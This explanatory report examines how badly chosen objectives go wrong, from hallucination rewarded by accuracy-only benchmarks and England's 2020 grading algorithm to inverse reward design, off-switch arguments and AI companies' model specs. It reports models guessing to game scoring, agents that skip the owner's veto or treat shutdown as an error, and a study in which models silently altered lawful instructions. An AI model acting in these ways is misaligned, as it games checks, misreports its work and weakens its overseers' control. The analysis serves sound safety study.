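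Other causes may also contribute at that later stage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that marking rewards guessing, but adds that training on people's preferences favours confident responses whether or not they are right. It also argues that models lack a good way to distinguish gaps in their knowledge from ambiguity in the question. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributes. Three of the four were at OpenAI in 2025, and their explanation moves some of the blame from the companies that train models to the benchmarks that rank them. A company can penalize wrong answers in its own training however benchmarks score them, and the lower error rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that models can learn to abstain.

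It is also unclear whose objective this was. OpenAI's rules rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, so a reward for guessing conflicts with what the company says it wants. The researchers who built SimpleQA did not intend accuracy alone to be its headline figure, but other people reported it that way. A model that guesses does achieve the objective by permitted means, and hardly anyone defends the result. Judged by the marking rule alone, this is as clear an example of a badly chosen objective as the health-care score. The rule is a plausible but partial explanation of why today's models hallucinate.

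### Taking marks off for wrong answers

Some exam boards have long penalized wrong answers to discourage blind guessing. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess gained on average 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 marks. Students who could rule out an option still had reason to guess. Kalai and colleagues list other exams with penalties, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine.

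Their proposal for language models generalizes this rule. The examiner picks a confidence level, t, below which the model should not answer. A right answer earns one mark, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) marks. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can then expect:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected mark is positive only if q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 marks, and the expected mark is q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 marks on average, one with a 75% chance breaks even, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6. With t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 marks. The old SAT rule corresponds to t = 0.2.

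Kalai and colleagues also want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. The right level of caution depends on the use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the penalty is secret, models can't adapt to it, so a cautious model will score higher under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the penalty is stated, one model can adjust its caution to suit, as students do when they read the instructions at the top of an exam paper.

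They tested this with four models from 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and published the results as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered every question twice. A simple safeguard then had the same model compare its two answers and replace them with "I don't know" if they disagreed. These are the average marks when the questions did not mention any penalty:

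| Model | No penalty, without safeguard | No penalty, with safeguard | Penalty of 1, without safeguard | Penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all of them. When the questions did state a penalty of one mark, all four models scored higher even without the safeguard, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Adding the safeguard raised their scores further.

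The models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when the question stated that there was no penalty, but in that condition they changed it to pick the better of the two answers and never decline, so the result is weaker support than it sounds.

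The first attempt to make the penalty part of the training objective, rather than only stating it in the test instructions, failed. Researchers gave a model a different t with each question and the matching penalty for errors, but it hallucinated about as often whatever t was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason. The training method compares several responses to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If half of the responses are right and the penalty is 3, the rewards are 1 and −3, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are still +1 and −1.

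The division had removed the penalty's size, much as rescaling every sitting of an exam to the same average removes any difference between cohorts. The researchers had written a sensible objective, but their method discarded the part that mattered, so this report classes the error as a fault in the implementation.

He and his colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1 (at t = 0.99 it is 99 marks), so without that division a few very strict questions could dominate the training. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for strict questions by a factor that shrinks as t rises. The factor applies equally to right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", so it does not affect when answering is worthwhile.

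*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer every question and state a confidence, c, in each answer. The reward includes a penalty equal to the square of the difference between c and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the probability of being right is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is smallest when c = q. The model therefore does best by reporting its real chance of being right, and users can decide which answers to trust.

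A reward for abstaining can also be too strong. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but gives no answers. The smaller model from He and colleagues avoided this. Over eight benchmarks, as the stated threshold t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. It had learned to respond to the penalty, but at t = 0.9 at least 90% of its answers should have been right.

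## How a bad objective can be caught before it does harm

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-care score only after hospitals had used it on thousands of patients, and OpenAI reconsidered the reward used to train its flattering version of GPT-4o only after releasing the model. In both cases people chose the target before the harm occurred, so they could have examined it sooner. Most of this checking is up to the principal, who can test an objective before giving it to the system. A system that can work out what its principal meant may also help by flagging an objective that looks wrong.

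### Writing down each inference

Psychometricians face a similar problem whenever someone uses a test score to make a decision. In an approach he developed from the early 1990s, Michael Kane treats the step from score to decision as a chain of inferences. To build a *validity argument*, the people who want to use the score write down each inference, state what has to be true for it to hold, and collect evidence for it.

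For example, using a driving test to decide whether to grant a licence takes four steps, which Kane calls scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The first is to infer that the examiner's count of faults is a fair score for this drive. The second is to infer that the candidate would have scored about the same on another day with another examiner. The third is to infer that people who do well with an examiner in the car also drive safely alone. The fourth is to decide that this score is good enough for a licence. Each step needs its own evidence, such as a second examiner's marks for scoring and accident records for extrapolation, and excellent evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

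A validity argument for England's 2020 grades might have looked like this:

| Inference | What had to be true | Evidence before results day |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Teachers' rankings put students in the order that exams would have | No direct test, because teachers had ranked nobody in 2019 |
| Generalization | A school's recent results, adjusted for GCSEs, predict this year's | Tests on 2019 data, with results that varied by subject and class size |
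| Extrapolation | A student's calculated grade is the one she would have earned | About 61% exact matches in 2019, using the real exam order |
| Decision | Universities can use the grade like any other A-level | A comparison with inconsistencies in ordinary marking |

The first row would have exposed the problem in the case of the best chemist in a class of twenty, because a ranking doesn't show how far ahead of her classmates she is. Anyone who had to justify going from "first in her class" to "not an A*" would have noticed that this information was missing.

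But Ofqual already knew much of what is in the table and judged the accuracy acceptable. A validity argument identifies the weakest inference, but someone still has to decide whether that inference is strong enough. Its main benefit in 2020 would have been to let ministers, schools and universities consider that decision in the spring.

The method might have been more useful for the health-care score, whose users inferred a patient's need from her predicted cost. Checking that inference required comparing how ill patients with the same predicted cost were, and hospitals had the medical records to do this.

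### Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so a benchmark that measures the wrong thing can become a bad objective for many companies. A test has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence about the ability or quality it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of benchmarks for language models.

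The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search, an automated screen and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each. They separated the *phenomenon* a benchmark is about from the *task* it sets and the *metric* that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

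| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested, among those given | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Papers that compare results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Papers that give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The 16% figure means most papers offer no way to tell whether one model beat another by luck. Psychometricians would hardly accept this for an exam, where they routinely estimate how much a student's score would change on a retake.

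About one benchmark in eight used only questions that were easily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger using AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which is a failure of extrapolation in Kane's terms.

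A benchmark may be good even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, so these figures don't measure how many benchmarks are misleading. The reviewers' judgments were also rough. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. But it is fairly easy to check whether a paper reports a statistical test, and careless reviewing is unlikely to explain a share as low as 16%.

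The first recommendation is to define the phenomenon being measured, including what the benchmark leaves out. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o would not have met this recommendation, because they left out sycophancy. More recent work, such as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), aims to measure validity numerically.

### Simulating results for individuals

A principal can also run invented people through a system and check the result for each one. For the chemistry class, a tester would keep the school's record fixed, improve the top student step by step, and note her grade each time. Once she ranked first, further improvement could affect her provisional grade only through her GCSEs. This test needs a candidate formula and one school's past results, but no data from 2020.

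Meadows told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual's search for anomalies in the real data flagged only about 0.2% of results. If that rate applied to A-levels, about 1,400 grades were flagged. Yet the tests on 2019 data suggested that about four in ten grades would be wrong. The two figures differ so much because Ofqual searched for results that stood out, such as those of a strong student at a weak school, and most wrong grades were off by only one. A student who missed a university place by one grade would not have looked like an anomaly.

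The same kind of test would have suited the UK's liver score. Its designers could have invented patients of every age and severity of illness, calculated their scores, and checked whether anyone under 45 could reach the top of the list. Average scores for each age group wouldn't show this, because a low average for younger patients might mean only that most of them are less ill.

### Publishing the error rates

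In July 2020, a month before results day, the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish its model for scrutiny. Ofqual published an outline on 21 July but withheld the algebra and the definition of a small class. According to a draft letter from 5 August in John Dickens's file of official emails for *Schools Week*, the reason was that students might work out their results early, or wrongly believe that they had.

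This is a fair reason to withhold the formula, but not the error rates. Ofqual calculated those from 2019 data, so publishing them would not have revealed anyone's 2020 grade. The letter instead gave an expected rise in A-level results of about 2% and an assurance that the vast majority of grades would be within one grade of the teachers'.

The choice of error rate matters too. Meadows told MPs that assessment experts generally want 90% of students to get a result within one grade of the right one. The A-level model averaged 98% on this measure, but about 61% if only exact matches count. Universities make offers in exact grades, so the lower figure was more relevant to students.

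Earlier publication would probably have exposed the problem, since outsiders saw much of it from the little that Ofqual had disclosed. On 5 August Kate Green, Labour's shadow education secretary, warned Williamson that the model would judge students on their schools' past results instead of their own merit, and would penalize schools that were improving fast. She based this on Ofqual's statement that it would "draw on the historical outcomes of a centre" and on the Scottish results of the day before. That evening an education department official referred to the "current concern over the outliers issue". Ministers could not have arranged exams in the eight days left before results day.

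### Appeals and consultation

Appeals usually come too late to prevent harm, and in 2020 they failed because students had no exam work to put forward. But writing the rules for appeals in advance is a useful check on an objective, because the principal has to ask what evidence could change a person's result. Under Ofqual's original rules, a student could appeal directly only over bias or discrimination. Her school could appeal on the grounds that the 2020 class was unlike earlier ones. Nobody could appeal on the grounds that a student would have done better in the exam. If no evidence from the people affected could change their results, the principal has reason to re-examine the objective, even if it is accurate on average.

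Appeals also favour people with the time and knowledge to use them. Thomas (2020), in *Algorithms and Equality*, argues that the students the model harmed most would have been least able to challenge it. Thomas, who directs the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, wants public bodies to assess in advance how such systems are likely to affect different groups, and to design them with the people affected. On this view, students and social scientists would have pointed out the problems with rankings and past results.

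That is plausible, but Ofqual did hold a public consultation in April, and respondents approved the aims. Few people would object to giving students their most likely grades, or to keeping standards steady. The conflict between the two aims becomes clear only when someone works out what a particular student will get. Ofqual might have received a different answer if it had shown people the chemist's case and asked whether they would accept it.

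### Treating the stated objective as evidence

All these checks depend on the principal thinking of the right question. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests a way for the system itself to allow for things the principal left out. The robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, where it would normally treat it as the definition, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

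People interpret speech in much the same way. If someone reports that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have used the word. *Inverse reward design* applies this reasoning to a designer who could have written other rewards. It assumes that she is likely to write a reward if it makes the robot behave well, by her own true standards, in the training environment:

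P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- w̃ is the stated objective, a list of weights on features such as steps across grass. w\* is the list of weights that would express what the designer really wants.
- M̃ is the training environment, meaning the world she pictured when she wrote w̃.
- ξ is a route the robot might take, and φ(ξ) counts the features along it. Multiplying these counts by the true weights and adding them up, w\* · φ(ξ), gives the route's true value.
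- E is the average over the routes that the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃.
- β measures how good the designer is at choosing objectives. If β is zero, she picks one at random. The larger it is, the more reliably she picks the best.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a probability, divide by the sum of the same expression over every objective she could have written.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out what the designer probably wants. It multiplies this likelihood by its *prior*, the probability it gave each possible w\* beforehand.

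### A designer who never thought of lava

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on a site with a dirt path and a shortcut across grass. She can write a reward that penalizes walking on grass, which sends the robot along the path, or one that doesn't, which sends it across the grass. The true value of each route depends on whether she minds about the grass:

| | Dirt path | Shortcut across grass |
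|---|---|---|
| She minds about the grass | 4 | 2 |
| She does not mind | 4 | 5 |

She writes the reward with the penalty. With β = 1, the probability that she would write this reward is e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 88%, if she minds about the grass, and e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁵), or 27%, if she doesn't. If the robot started with even odds, its probability that she minds is now 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%.

The training site had no lava, and the designer never thought about it. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her choice of reward provides no evidence about lava. If the robot started with a 50% probability that lava is dangerous, that probability stays at 50%. This is true even with a more skilled designer. With β = 3, the robot becomes 95% sure about the grass but remains at 50% about the lava.

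Now the robot encounters lava at a new site. Crossing it is worth 6 if the lava is harmless and −100 if it isn't, and going round is worth 4. A robot that takes the reward literally finds no penalty for lava and crosses. The other robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, calculates an average value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 100 = −47 for crossing, and goes round.

The result depends on the prior. If the robot starts with a 1% probability that lava is dangerous, the average value of crossing is 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 100 = 4.94, so it crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible objectives instead of the average. In their simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava even when the designer had given them no way to identify it. The method worked less well when software first classified every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target,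 because the labels were not a simple weighted sum of the raw observations, which made it harder for the robot to work out how uncertain it should be.

Planning for the worst makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold at the new site. The researchers expected that asking the designer would work better, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the system choose informative questions for her. The system can ask these questions before anyone notices a problem, whereas updating a proxy during use has to wait until someone does.

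England's 2020 grades partly resemble the lava example. In an ordinary year, students' own work decides who gets which grade, so regulators would produce the same results whether they aimed only for a steady national distribution or also for each student's work to determine her grade. Years of success with the first objective were therefore no evidence that people would accept grades that met only that objective. The comparison is imperfect because Williamson, unlike the robot's designer, knew about the new situation when he wrote his instruction.

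### Why an uncertain system accepts correction

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues had put the same idea in a more general form, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine both work toward what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine has to learn it from what the person does, including any attempt to stop the machine.

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a folder of old files. Deleting them is worth 10 to the owner if nobody needs them and −20 if somebody does, and the agent estimates an 80% chance that nobody does. Deleting them at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and leaving them alone is worth 0. If the agent instead proposes the deletion and lets the owner stop it, she will allow it if nobody needs the files and block it if somebody does, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

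In general, if U is the value of the action to the owner, the agent compares:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0) = value of deciding alone

An agent that is unsure what its owner wants never does worse by waiting for her decision, provided she makes no mistakes, and it does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. An agent with a fixed objective gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the owner stops it. The uncertain agent has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because an owner who reaches for it gives the agent information about what she wants.

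### How that reason can disappear

The argument relies on the agent having a sensible prior and a sensible model of the owner. This table adds an overconfident agent, and an owner who the agent thinks makes the wrong decision 5% of the time:

| Agent's probability that nobody needs the files | Delete at once | Wait, if the owner never errs | Wait, if the owner errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
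| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the overconfident agent thinks the owner errs 5% of the time, it deletes the files without waiting for her, because it expects her to block good deletions more often than bad ones. It does this even if somebody needs the files and the owner would have known. The agent with the 80% probability also stops waiting once it thinks she errs more than a third of the time.

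Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, made this objection with several examples in which a programmer's error in setting out the possible rewards removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on inverse reward design, which can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true objective. If the robot in the example had given dangerous lava a probability of zero, no calculation would have raised it. The designer therefore still has to foresee the possibility of lava to put it in the prior.

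Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, points out that learning reduces the uncertainty. Once a machine calculates that it has nothing more to learn from people, it treats an order to stop as a mistake. People want an off switch mainly in case the machine has learned the wrong thing with high confidence. A defender can reply that a machine which has learned correctly doesn't need stopping, but that doesn't address this case.

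A system that reinterprets its orders too freely is also dangerous. Suppose Ofqual had decided that Williamson really wanted accurate grades for individuals, and had issued the teachers' grades on 13 August without telling anyone. The chemist would have got her A*. But Ofqual would also have decided how to divide the unfairness between the students of 2020 and those of other years, a choice that belonged to a minister who answers to Parliament. People are entitled to make choices that their agents think unwise, and an agent that acts on what they "really" want can take this right away while believing that it is helping.

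In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally if its model of them is right, but can do worse if the model is wrong. They suggested that robots should sometimes depart from an order but err on the side of obedience.

### Obeying, advising and refusing

An agent that doubts its orders can carry them out, argue against them or refuse. Ofqual began by arguing, advising ministers in writing on 16 March 2020 that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to adjust teachers' estimates in a way that was fair to every student. It recommended socially distanced or delayed exams instead, but according to Taylor's testimony to the House of Commons Education Committee, the government announced two days later that exams were cancelled.

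Ofqual then obeyed, and continued to advise the government. Julie Swan, its director of general qualifications, told MPs that it met the schools minister every week. On 1 May it warned a group of ministers about the risk of widespread dissatisfaction. On 7 August, six days before results day, it briefed the prime minister's office on the main faults, which were the risks to outlying students and improving schools, and the effect of small classes. Swan said nothing changed because there was no alternative. That was close to true by August, but in March Ofqual had offered ministers several.

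Taylor explained that the education secretary decides policy, and that Ofqual could refuse a direction only if following it would directly contradict Ofqual's statutory duties. This direction arguably did, since public confidence was one of those duties and Taylor later called it a mistake to think the public would ever accept such grades. But he said it would have been wrong for Ofqual to ignore the minister just because it doubted that the public would trust the result.

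Taylor's position is reasonable for a regulator. In March, public distrust was only a forecast, and a regulator that can refuse any policy it expects to be unpopular is effectively making policy itself. But Taylor's position also lets a bad objective go ahead whenever ministers hear the warnings and carry on. A wider power to refuse would have stopped this objective, but it would also let officials block good policies they had misjudged.

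### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies have to strike a similar balance when they decide how a model should respond to an instruction that seems mistaken. Anthropic sets out its answer in a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that the company chose to instil "good judgment" through this 84-page document instead of hard-coding a list of rules. It did so partly because a rule can fail to serve its purpose in a case its author did not foresee, as in the lava example.

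*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals behind them. If a course of action looks mistaken, Claude should say so and then respect the principal's decision. It may refuse a task it considers seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but it must be open about refusing. It should not present deliberately weakened work as what the person asked for, or use deception or sabotage to resist correction.

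OpenAI gives its models a *chain of command*, which ranks the company's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model could set aside an instruction that it suspected was a mistake. In the company's example of a misunderstood task, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. OpenAI wanted models to notice when an action depends on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask when necessary.

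OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their control. OpenAI therefore wants the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help her reconsider. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that she may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as her decision. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. Models must also support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and report any disagreement.

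The two companies thus give similar advice about mistaken instructions, which is to speak up and then leave the decision to the person. They differ more over refusal, where Anthropic leaves room for Claude's own ethical judgment and OpenAI relies more on set categories of harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Mowshowitz thinks the new version has, if anything, widened this contrast between rules and character. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Williamson's direction would have been a hard case, because it was lawful, had a reasonable purpose and came from the person entitled to give it.

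A model that followed either company's rules would probably have warned Williamson, proposed alternatives, and written the formula when he insisted, much as Ofqual did. The rules help most when a principal has overlooked something, and much less when the principal has heard the warning and decided to go ahead.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' published rules and what their models do. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with its Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

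*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models weaken or alter an instruction without mentioning it, which is the opposite fault to literal obedience. The study gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 showed this fault in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with a high of 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon.

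Some of those changes may have improved the documents, but making them silently conflicts with Anthropic's rule about being open. It also defeats the purpose of advising, since a principal who never learns of the objection can't correct the instruction or explain why it was right. It is unclear from the results whether Anthropic's emphasis on judgment caused the overrides, because the models differ in many other ways. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of the changes, they admitted in about three-quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgment.
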